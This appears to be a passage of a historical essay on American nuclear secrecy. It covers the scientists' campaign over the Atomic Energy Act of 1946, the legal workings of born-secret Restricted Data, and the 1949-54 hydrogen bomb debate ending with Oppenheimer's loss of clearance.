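According to APS, the scientists who opposed the bill argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the world needed international control of atomic weapons. In *A peril and a hope*, a history of the movement, Alice Kimball Smith (1965) writes that their wider message to the public was that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defence against it existed, and an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

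The scientists could argue much of their case without revealing secrets. Civilian control was a political question on which any citizen could have a view. They could cite physics that had been in print since 1939, and the Smyth Report, to show that other countries would get the bomb. They could also describe from experience how compartmentalization had hampered research, as Szilard did before a Senate committee in December.

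The scientists had more trouble when someone asked for details. The Franck Report had warned that other countries might have bombs within ten years, but scientists defending such an estimate in public could not discuss how fast American plants produced plutonium, or what Groves knew about the world's uranium and thorium supplies. They also could not mention the size of the American stockpile or the possibility of a much more powerful weapon. Groves and the War Department had access to most of this information. They could not publish it either, but they could imply that it supported them, and most members of Congress had no way to check.

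The scientists also could not use their strongest evidence that the military might ignore their advice, which was what had happened to the Franck Report and the Szilard petition. Both were still secret that autumn, so the public debated whether to give the Army lasting influence over atomic energy without knowing how it had treated scientists who objected to the bombing of Japanese cities.

Critics often told the scientists to stick to established scientific facts. Drueding writes that the movement was unable or unwilling to do so, and claimed authority on atomic politics as well as physics. The critics had a point, since knowing how a reactor works does not make someone an expert on relations with the Soviet Union. In June the Scientific Panel had itself said it had no special competence in politics. But the demand was partly unfair, because many of the facts that would have supported the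 scientists' political claims were classified. A scientist who kept to facts he could publish would have had little to say about policy.

### McMahon's bill

The scientists also needed a bill they could support. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg tried and failed to create a joint committee with the House. Brien McMahon then set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired. It held daily hearings until 20 December, when he introduced a substitute for the May-Johnson bill. McMahon's original version represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

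According to Quist, this version distinguished "basic scientific information", which scientists could share freely, from "related technical information", whose distribution the government would restrict. This was close to what physicists wanted, because they could have gone back to publishing research on the nucleus while bomb designs stayed secret.

Nobody found a good way to separate basic physics from weapons information. The number of neutrons that a plutonium nucleus releases when it splits is a basic fact that any student of fission would want to know, but a designer also needs it to calculate a critical mass. Tolman's committee had faced the same problem a month earlier and had held back the nuclear properties of critical isotopes. Urey, one of the movement's leaders, sat on that committee, so even a scientist who wanted more openness had accepted that some basic physics should not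 be released yet.

In a letter dated 1 February 1946, Truman gave McMahon important support by telling him that the commission should consist "exclusively of civilians", though these could include former members of the armed forces. Truman wrote that he had studied the question further since his October message and had drawn on the "expressions of public opinion" at the hearings. The letter is some of the best evidence that the public campaign affected the President's position, although he had reason to praise McMahon's hearings when writing to him.

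Groves opposed the new bill. He thought its security provisions were weak and that it gave the armed forces too small a role. He still wanted part-time commissioners, and he objected to civilian custody of the weapons.

That same month, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed the ring, and the two governments had kept the matter quiet. In March, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the Canadian part of the bomb project. Members of Congress already worried that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic information, and Quist writes that the reports of spying reinforced this worry.

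The news also made the scientists' position harder. Drueding writes that as senators tightened the bill, its opponents portrayed scientists who disagreed with the changes as potential spies. By March, a physicist's argument for open exchange with foreign colleagues, which could seem idealistic in January, sounded to some people like a defence of Nunn May.

The spy case was probably not the only reason for the final Act's secrecy provisions. Quist also attributes them to Congress's conclusion that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable, so that a law controlling one had to control them all. McMahon's distinction would have been a problem even without Gouzenko's defection, but the defection made Congress much less likely to settle doubtful cases in favour of publication.

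The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote on 1 June. It then went to the House Military Affairs Committee, which had handled May's bill the previous autumn. The committee held hearings from 11 to 26 June. The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

### What the movement won and lost

The scientists clearly won on civilian control. The final text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of the programme. The armed forces received a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on atomic matters with military applications.

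The Act also created a General Advisory Committee of civilians to advise the commission on scientific and technical matters and meet at least four times a year. Szilard had complained in 1944 that scientists had no regular way to send collective advice to the people in charge. The committee gave a few of them one, but the President chose its members, so it suited eminent people who already had access to officials better than it suited the young staff who had led the campaign.

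The scientists lost almost completely on secrecy. The Act placed nearly all information on atomic energy under government control and allowed the death penalty for some disclosures meant to injure the United States. That penalty was harsher than the ten-year sentences in the May-Johnson bill that had alarmed scientists. According to Quist, the Act's controls went beyond any that Congress had imposed before or has since.

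The scientists also failed to get international control. Smith describes them trying to persuade the government to share its new knowledge with Russia and to make the bomb a tool of peace. The United States took a plan to the United Nations that Drueding says the scientists liked, but negotiations were deadlocked within a few years. Drueding judges that international control was the scientists' most important goal and the one they least understood how to pursue. Their influence came mainly from American public opinion, which had little effect on foreign governments.

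Later writers generally credit the scientists with an important part in defeating the May-Johnson bill. Drueding counts the bill's defeat and McMahon's Act as political victories for them, and The President and the Bomb singles out the scientists' movement for arguing that the bill gave the military too much power. The scientists had help from legislators who disliked the bill, from civic groups and eventually from Truman, so it is hard to say whether they could have stopped it alone. But May's committee had heard the bill's main supporters within a week of Truman's message, and without the protests the bill might well have become law that autumn.

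McMahon's Act was less clearly a victory. The scientists won on civilian control, where they could make their whole case in public and many politicians already agreed with them, but they lost on secrecy. On that issue they were asking Congress to trust their judgment about which facts were safe to release, and they often couldn't have shown that a particular fact was harmless without discussing it. This made their argument weaker than one they might have made in private, though it was probably not the main reason they lost, given the spy case and the difficulty of separating safe facts from dangerous ones.

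Some of the campaigners later suffered for their politics. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee for Atomic Information, one of the movement's educational bodies, dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that the reason was political, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it was trying to remove possible communist influence. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or in other left-wing causes found it increasingly hard to get the clearances their work required. Condon, by then head of the National Bureau of Standards, faced accusations of associating with spies. He spent years defending himself before the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which never proved anything against him.

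The movement also became more cautious. Members were asked in internal memos to separate political opinions from scientific facts, as their critics had demanded in 1945. By 1950, Drueding writes, financial and political troubles had largely ended the movement, although its federation, renamed the Federation of American Scientists in 1946, survived. In a May 1949 newsletter, the Federation of American Scientists (1949) compared a new attack on the commission's policies to the fight for McMahon's bill. One issue was whether students seeking fellowships for non-secret work should have to pass any test besides scholarship.

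## How born-secret classification works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined a category of information called Restricted Data. Any fact about nuclear weapons that fit the definition was automatically secret, without anyone having to mark it. Restricted Data is different from Restricted, the lowest of the wartime grades, and can be Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. According to Quist, the Act and its 1954 successor were the only American statutes that had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

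### The definition

The 1946 Act defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and added data about making fissionable material or generating power with it. It excluded data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided could be published without "adversely affecting the common defense and security".

The definition is broad mainly because of its opening words. "All data" includes information of any importance, and "concerning" includes facts that merely relate to a weapon. "Utilization" covers military use as well as engineering, so the number of bombs at an airbase could be covered. The clause on fissionable material covers information about plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

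The clause on power covers civilian reactors, which Congress had decided it could not separate from weapons. Senator Edwin Johnson recalled scientists testifying that a country using uranium for power was already 75 per cent of the way to a weapon.

The definition does not depend on who discovered a fact, where they discovered it, or whether others already know it. Read literally, it covers a textbook explanation of how a reactor works, unless the Commission has decided to release that information.

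Congress replaced the Act in 1954, largely so that private companies could build reactors. The new definition covers data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", on making "special nuclear material", and on using that material to produce energy. Adding "design" probably made little difference, since a bomb design would nearly always have included data on its manufacture. "Special nuclear material" means plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission adds to the list. According to a Senate report, the new term was meant to cover fuel for fusion reactors, such as tritium.

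Both Acts also directed the Commission to encourage the exchange of scientific information. The 1946 Act gave scientific progress as the reason, and the 1954 Act added industrial progress and public understanding. According to Quist, these additions provided the basis for many later releases.

### Secret without a decision

Most American secrets, such as the plans for a new tank, are classified under a presidential executive order. Information becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that it meets the order's standards. The order also applies only to information that the government owns or controls, so officials cannot use it to classify an engineer's private design for a tank. A 1917 law did, however, let the Commissioner of Patents keep some private patents secret.

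Information can be Restricted Data without anyone deciding to classify it, no matter who produces it. Quist writes that the government has no power to make information Restricted Data, only to declassify it. He adds in a footnote that someone still has to judge whether a new fact fits the definition. The Department of Energy, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy powers in 1977, now makes that judgment.

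The current rules for born-secret classification appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Officials treat new nuclear information that fits the definition as classified until the Department of Energy's Director of Classification rules on it, so a delay keeps it secret. Other information stays unclassified until an official classifies it.

The rule suited the conditions of 1946. The government owned almost all fissionable material and ran the laboratories that studied it, so nearly every new fact about atomic energy already came from a secret programme. Other military technology often came from private firms that hoped to sell it, and the government could hardly treat their ideas as secret from the start.

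The government has made at least one exception to the born-secret rule, for new ways of separating isotopes. Researchers could work openly on any method other than gaseous diffusion or the gas centrifuge until it showed a "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities of special nuclear material, at which point information about it became classified.

### Offences and injunctions

The U.S. Code makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data in three main situations:

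| Section of Title 42 | Who can commit the offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2274(b) | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
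| 2277 | Present and former government employees, contractors, licensees and their staff, and members of the armed forces; also anyone who conspires to pass on or receive the data | Knowledge of, or reason to believe, both that the data is Restricted Data and that the recipient is not authorised to have it | $12,500 fine |

Under section 2274(b), it is enough that the accused had reason to expect harm; prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused wanted to cause it. The foreign nation that benefits need not be an enemy, so in principle the section could apply to someone who helped an ally.

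Section 2277 does not require that the person expect harm. A weapons designer who explains a classified component to an uncleared friend violates it, even if the friend tells nobody. The section's conspiracy clause could also apply to a journalist who arranges to receive the data from an insider. The penalty is only a fine, but the U.S. Code provisions on Restricted Data leave other laws, including the Espionage Act, in force.

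In 1969 Congress softened these provisions by abolishing the death penalty for disclosures intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country. In 1990, however, it dropped a requirement that the Attorney General expressly direct any prosecution under section 2274, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

The government can also try to stop a disclosure before it happens. Under *42 USC 2280*, if the Commission, or now the department, judges that someone has broken the Act or is about to, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction. The court may, but need not, grant one if the department shows that a violation has happened or is about to happen.

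*Violations*, a short regulation from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, provides for injunctions against breaches of the Atomic Energy Act. The law has no such explicit provision for ordinary classified information, which the regulation leaves to the sanctions in the executive order. An injunction against an unpublished article is a prior restraint, an order that stops a publication before it appears. In 1979 the *Progressive* case tested whether the Constitution allows a prior restraint under the Act.

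### Declassification and military-use data

Under the 1946 Act, the five commissioners could declassify information only if publishing it would not adversely affect the country's security. Quist reports that the Commission's second Director of Classification found this hard to establish because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. Even so, in 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000.

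The 1954 Act allows publication if it poses no "undue risk" to the common defence and security. This lets officials accept a small risk for a worthwhile benefit. The Act also requires a continuous review of what can be released.

The current criteria are in *How is information initially determined to be RD?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The director considers whether publication would help another country or terrorists obtain a weapon, and whether it would harm foreign relations. He must also consider the value of publication to public discussion and the economy, and whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. He cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret.

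These rules are more lenient than the statute. Under the Act, all data within its definition are secret, and risk matters only when someone proposes to release them. The regulations let the director classify new information only if there is an undue risk. Quist questioned whether an earlier version of the rule on doubtful cases was lawful, since the Act gives officials no discretion to leave such information unclassified.

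Officials used to read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as barring them from making declassified information secret again, so they could not control it after its release. They came to regret some releases made between 1955 and 1978, especially after India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some weapons information it had already declassified. The department's 1998 regulations also allowed it to classify new information in a declassified subject area, unless that information had already spread widely.

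A leak does not declassify information. If the leak is authoritative or credible enough, the department will consider declassifying the information, but everyone with access must keep treating it as secret until it is declassified.

The 1954 Act also created a category for data that "relates primarily to the military utilization of atomic weapons". The Commission and the Department of Defense could jointly remove such data from Restricted Data and protect it as an ordinary defence secret, so soldiers could use it with their normal military clearances. Officials called it Formerly Restricted Data, a confusing name because the information is still classified. Publishing it requires the agreement of both agencies, and the President decides if they disagree.

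This category can include the facts most relevant to deployment decisions, such as where particular weapons are stationed. A designer cleared for Restricted Data does not automatically learn these facts, because the need-to-know rule still applies. A second department must agree before they can be made public.

### Private ideas

The Act restricts passing on Restricted Data, but it does not forbid anyone to think of it. Quist points out the odd result that a person could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it because they lacked a clearance or a need to know.

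The Commission used its powers against private work in the mid-to-late 1960s, when it asked four companies to stop researching the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. All four stopped. They held access permits, which since 1955 had let businesses see Restricted Data with civilian uses. Because the companies had chosen to join a government programme, their case is weak evidence of how those powers applied to people who had never dealt with the Commission.

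In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a private company was studying controlled fusion, and it was unclear how far the government could control the Restricted Data the company produced. Today's regulations presume that magnetic confinement, which uses magnetic fields to hold hot fusion fuel in place, is unclassified.

In 1998 the Department of Energy limited its own power to classify information that someone has produced without a government contract. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must now make that decision in writing and cannot delegate it. The department must also announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, though the notice need not reveal any details.

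The Secretary first used this power on 26 June 2001, for some privately generated information about SILEX, a process that separates isotopes with lasers.

Later changes have kept this safeguard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) reproduces the older wording, under which the Department of Energy "may classify RD [restricted data] which is privately generated". Taken literally, that means classifying information that is already secret by law. The department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) revised the regulations so that it "may" classify privately generated information "as RD", which sounds more like a decision that makes the information secret. Two sets of amendments in 2023 left this section unchanged, and the Department of Energy (2023) treated the second as making no substantive changes.

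The requirement that the Secretary personally decide on private ideas could still lapse. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (May 2026) would make the classification regulations, which contain that requirement, expire on 13 July 2031 unless the department extended them. The department promised to withdraw the rule if it received significant adverse comments by 29 June 2026. If the regulations expired, the Act would still cover private ideas.

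### Three documents

A student with no clearance could design a fission bomb from public sources, as the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips did in 1976. The design would fit the Act's definition even if every fact in it came from a library, but writing it would not be an offence. Section 2277 would not normally apply to a student who had never worked for the government, a contractor or a licensee. The student would break section 2274 only by passing the design on with harmful intent, or with reason to believe that someone would use it against the United States or to help a foreign nation. Prosecutors could argue this more easily if the student published the design in a magazine than if the student showed it to a tutor.

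Under the Act, the student's design may have been secret from the start. The regulations suggest that it is not classified unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary says so, but an agency's regulations cannot repeal an Act of Congress. The student could not easily find out in advance whether the design was classified, because the department's detailed classification guides are available only to people with a need to know.

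If a newspaper prints a correct account of how a hydrogen bomb works and a reporter asks a cleared physicist whether it is right, the physicist must not answer. The regulations forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on such a claim, because an adversary could learn from an expert's confirmation which published account to believe. An answer that reveals Restricted Data may also violate section 2277. Even a denial could be risky, since a physicist who denied false claims and stayed silent about true ones would soon give the true ones away.

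A physicist without a clearance has more freedom than one with a clearance, but the born-secret rule still applies. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) describe how they felt free to comment on a draft magazine article about the hydrogen bomb because they had no access to secret information on such weapons and therefore "could reveal nothing classified". Under the born-secret rule, however, a correct guess of their own could have been Restricted Data, even though it did not come from the government. They also worked at Argonne National Laboratory, a government contractor, so section 2277 could have applied to them if they had reason to believe that the guess was Restricted Data.

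The third document is an essay arguing that the United States should never use nuclear weapons against cities. A moral or political opinion is not "data", so the Act does not cover it, whether or not the author has a clearance. Much of the supporting evidence is also available, because the regulations presume that the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified, along with the date, place and approximate yield of American tests and anything solely about public health.

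Other evidence may be secret. The regulations presume that the deployments and yields of specific weapons are Restricted Data, as are their vulnerabilities to sabotage or unauthorised use. An author who knew that a particular weapon was easy to set off without permission could not publish that fact without approval, even if it were the best argument in the essay. The author could still say that such weapons were dangerous, but readers would have to take the claim on trust.

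This author would be better protected than Szilard was in 1945, when the Army treated anything that might injure the government's prestige as secret. Current regulations forbid officials to classify nuclear information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to spare anyone embarrassment. People with access can challenge a classification, and their agencies must ensure that they do not suffer for it. But officials review the challenge, first in the agency and then in the department, and the evidence stays secret during the review.

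### The case for the rule, and the doubts

Supporters of the rule argue that a new discovery about nuclear weapons might be so dangerous that the government must control it immediately. If the discovery became secret only after the government decided to classify it, the discoverer could publish first. It also makes no difference to an adversary whether a useful fact came from Los Alamos or a private garage. DeVolpi and colleagues, who criticise nuclear secrecy in general, accept that it can help slow the spread of these weapons.

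These are good arguments for controlling a few important discoveries, such as a much cheaper way to enrich uranium. They are weaker arguments for a definition that covers nearly all nuclear information and relies on officials to release the harmless parts. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for one of the department's contractors, said the words "born classified" gave people in his profession "unanswerable authority".

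Scientists have also doubted that the rule could work for long. In August 1946, the month Truman signed the Act, the four senior scientists who reviewed Manhattan Project documents for release told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". They thought trying to do so even for a year or two was bad for the country. Glenn Seaborg, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made a similar point in 1965, adding that other countries had their own uranium and scientists.

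The reviewers were probably right about basic physics, which other countries could rediscover, but their argument is weaker for engineering. A country may know that a process works and still need years to get it working, so keeping the details secret can delay it. The current regulations partly reflect this difference by presuming that basic science is unclassified and that the critical steps in producing nuclear material are classified.

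It is also uncertain how far the government could enforce the rule against people who never agreed to keep its secrets. The centrifuge companies stopped when the Commission asked them to, so no court had to decide whether it could force them. When Quist wrote, the government had gone to court only once to control Restricted Data held by an uncooperative private party, and it dropped that case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

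## The hydrogen bomb debate among cleared scientists, 1949 to 1954

In the autumn of 1949 the US government had to decide whether to rush development of a hydrogen bomb. Nearly all the relevant facts were Restricted Data, so most of the debate took place among people with security clearances. Some of the country's leading physicists argued against the weapon and lost, and secrecy then limited what they could tell the public about their reasons.

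A hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super, gets its energy from fusing light nuclei such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In the designs of the time, a fission bomb supplied the heat to start the reaction. Teller had pursued the idea since 1942 but had made little progress. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the decision to build the bomb, cites Teller's recollection that three senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months working on it from 1947 to 1949.

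Interest in the hydrogen bomb revived in September 1949, when an American plane picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for "a quantum jump in our planning". Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator McMahon that they now feared America could lose a war. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee what to do.

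### The committee's advice

Eight of the committee's nine members met in the last days of October, and Oppenheimer chaired the meeting. Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should refuse to make that effort.

In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. It warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once one did, builders could enlarge the explosion by adding cheap deuterium, and only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its size. The committee wrote that using the bomb would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

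All eight members opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about whether to rule out the weapon for good. Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley signed a majority annex, which said that a super bomb "should never be produced". They did not think an American programme would deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and they argued that if the Soviets ever used such a weapon, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs.

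Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their renunciation conditional on a pledge not to develop it, which the President would invite other nations to join. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, set out the military argument in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy only 100 times the area. He thought about thirty atomic bombs could be as effective against any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium, a rare form of hydrogen needed to start the reaction, would take reactor time that could have produced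 four more. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was only two to three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

McMahon thought this kind of comparison undermined the moral case against the Super. He asked Truman why burning 1,000 square miles with one Super was worse than burning the same area with 143 atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not.

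Galison and Bernstein also find gaps in the committee's reasoning. Fermi and Rabi thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, but implied that America would need the Super if the Soviets built one. They did not explain why. Nor did the committee's members explain why they now opposed work on the Super after supporting slow work on it since 1947.

### What the public could know

At the October meeting, Conant asked whether the government could reveal that it was considering a hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, replied that Truman could announce it but privately doubted that he would. The committee then recommended declassifying enough for a public statement that would name deuterium as the main source of energy and describe the scale of the destruction, but omit how the bomb was ignited and the role of tritium.

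On 9 November the commissioners split three to two against the Super, but all five asked Truman for a public discussion. Some scientists on both sides preferred silence. Karl Compton, who wanted the bomb, feared alerting the Soviet Union. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos and opposed the bomb, feared that a public quarrel would push the Soviets into a race. Szilard, also an opponent, wanted the government to make a generous peace offer before it put the question to the public.

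The public learned of the debate by accident, after a senator mentioned the Super on television and *The Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November. Truman responded by forbidding government employees and scientific advisers to speak publicly about it. More leaks followed in January, and a public debate began without most of the people who knew the subject best.

In January 1950, senators pressed for the bomb in the newspapers, and two prominent scientists, Arthur Compton and Urey, joined them. The New York Review of Books therefore goes too far in describing the decision as one made with "no public discussion at all". Compton and Urey could speak because neither was then a government adviser. The committee's members, who had the most detailed case against the bomb, had to stay silent.

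On 31 January 1950, a committee of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and a reluctant Lilienthal recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting and announced that day that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. According to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1950), the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Truman did not mention that he had ordered a review of American strategy, or that he had barred the release of further official information about the bomb without his approval.

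Open discussion seems unlikely to have changed the result, though Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, suggested it might have. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent supported building the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it. Galison and Bernstein think Truman's decision was virtually inevitable, given his own views, his concern about congressional and public opinion, and his respect for Acheson's analysis.

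The same poll, however, found opinion almost evenly divided, with 48 per cent in favour of seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something close to this three months earlier, but the respondents could not have known that. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for international control before proceeding, though most expected the attempt to fail. On 10 March, Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the bomb, although no one yet knew whether it would work.

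The government kept the committee's report secret until 1974, so for a quarter of a century outsiders could not use it to assess the committee's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A year after its release, the physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American, that this opposition had been "basically correct".

### The order of March 1950

When Lilienthal brought the news to the General Advisory Committee on 31 January, he wrote in his diary that the meeting was like a funeral party, "especially when I said we were all gagged". Scientists could still express some opinions publicly. On 3 February, twelve physicists, including Bethe, publicly asked the government to pledge never to use the bomb first. Nine days later, Oppenheimer told a national television audience that it was dangerous to base such decisions on secret facts. He thought the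 relevant facts would be of little use to an enemy.

In directives of 11 and 17 March, the Commission barred its employees and consultants from discussing even the unclassified technical aspects of thermonuclear (fusion) weapons. The Gisborne Herald's *"Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb* (1950) says the ban covered information that was not secret and had appeared in print before the project began. The Commission also appealed to former staff to keep quiet. Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that the Commission soon withdrew the wording of its order but apparently left the order itself in place.

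Bethe had meanwhile written an article about the bomb for the April issue of *Scientific American*, to correct technical misconceptions and argue against the weapon on moral grounds. According to the historian Alfred McCoy, writing in the magazine in 2020, Bethe had sent his draft to colleagues and the Commission saw it. The Commission telegraphed the magazine to stop publication when the presses were already running. The editor, Gerard Piel, asked which passages were dangerous and was told only that any details could compromise national security. After a private confrontation, the Commission agreed to let the article appear with what McCoy calls "ritual deletions".

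The printers had already printed 3,000 copies. According to another article in Scientific American, a Commission agent, Alvin Ryan, burned them on 20 March and supervised the melting of four printing plates. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* describes a government raid on the magazine's offices. McCoy's account draws on Piel's recollections. In it, Donald Miller, who had helped Piel relaunch the magazine in 1948, suggested burning the copies because someone could piece shredded ones back together, and the security officers agreed.

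MuckRock reports that the Commission removed four technical paragraphs but left Bethe's moral argument. Piel said the cuts included information already in print, and his editors told reporters they had not considered any of the deleted material secret, according to the Press' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). That same month the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) carried an article by Bethe and one titled "The Physics of the H-Bomb".

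The Commission had some reason to treat Bethe differently from other writers, since an expert who had worked on the bomb could confirm published ideas just by repeating them. But this reasoning gives the government the most control over the people best able to correct public mistakes. Acting on it in this case also drew attention to the article. Piel feared that someone would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was then accusing officials of communist sympathies, so he told *The New York Times* first. The *Times* reported the burning on its front page on 1 April.

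Secrecy also hampered the bomb project. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, needed theoretical physicists but could not tell them how much work remained. On 27 March, a week after the burning, he asked the Commission to inform scientists generally of "the real state of affairs in the H-bomb field". He thought Stalin would probably learn very little from an official statement.

The arrest of Klaus Fuchs made scientists even more cautious. Truman learned of Fuchs's spying on 1 February, the day after his announcement. Strauss told FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that the case would make many of Fuchs's fellow scientists "very careful of what they say publicly". On 15 March the House passed a bill to stiffen the penalties for disclosing secrets. The same day, the Federation of American Scientists and ten other national organisations released a letter asking Truman for a commission to help the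 public debate weapons policy.

### The case for private advice

*A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*, signed by Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952), describes the committee's methods. Most of its letters to the Atomic Energy Commission were highly classified, according to the text from the American Institute of Physics. The members usually discussed difficult questions with the commissioners before writing to them. They also shared their minutes with the Commission to help it understand their views, but asked it not to circulate them more widely.

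This privacy probably made it easier for the advisers to change their minds. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and nine days later he signed the majority annex. Rabi and Fermi both leaned towards going ahead on the Saturday of the meeting and opposed it on the Sunday. Such reversals might have been embarrassing if they had already taken a public position. The advisers also had real secrets to discuss, including how to ignite the bomb.

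The General Advisory Committee gave its advice in private, but the hydrogen bomb's supporters still lobbied against it. Rabi later regretted that the committee's members had gone home after their meeting while the supporters approached commissioners and senators, and he accused the supporters of defying the rules. They could answer that Oppenheimer was lobbying too, and that they had no official committee through which to reach the President. People with good connections had an advantage, and nobody outside the classified debate could check their claims.

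The committee's own proposal would have avoided much of this difficulty. Under it, the government could have told the public that a choice existed and what the weapon would do, while keeping the committee's discussions and the bomb's design secret. Citizens could have judged whether to seek a treaty first without knowing how to ignite deuterium.

### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Technical progress soon weakened the committee's case. In the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new design that used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Oppenheimer later said it was clear from then on that the programme would succeed. In late September 1952 an Atomic Energy Commission letter announced "a strictly limited program of public reporting" on the coming tests, and the United States tested a hydrogen device that November. According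 to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, the public got its first real look at the programme only after the much larger explosion of 1 March 1954.

Oppenheimer lost access to the work in December 1953, when the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance. Kenneth Nichols, its general manager, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past associations with communists. The others were that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to develop it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

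A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. During the war Haakon Chevalier, a friend at Berkeley, had sounded him out about passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he later gave security officers contradictory accounts, apparently to protect his friends. When the board's lawyer asked why he had lied, he answered, "Because I was an idiot." Wellerstein (2015), in *Oppenheimer, Unredacted*, considers the Chevalier incident the most damaging part of the case.

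Oppenheimer had presented his 1949 advice as opposition to a crash programme at that time. An excerpt in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* shows the lawyer reading him the annex's statement that a super bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the programme itself.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and its majority counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. On 29 June the Commission, now chaired by Strauss, voted four to one to uphold the result, with Smyth dissenting. The Commission's majority relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and said it attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate.

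That disclaimer is hard to accept completely. The Commission had known about the Chevalier incident when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, before he opposed the bomb. His false statements were still a serious matter for anyone with a clearance, so his views on the bomb were probably one reason for the case but not the only one. The government also didn't need a hearing to stop taking his advice, since his consulting contract was due to expire the day after the ruling. As Rabi testified, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him period" (quoted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

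Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could still express opinions about nuclear weapons, but officials could no longer show him the secret information he needed to advise on them. His colleagues had also seen what might happen to an adviser whose policy was rejected. The FBI was already collecting scientists' doubts about one another. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* reports from the Bureau's files that in April 1952 a dean of chemistry at Berkeley told agents he was "doubtful as to the loyalty" of a scientist.

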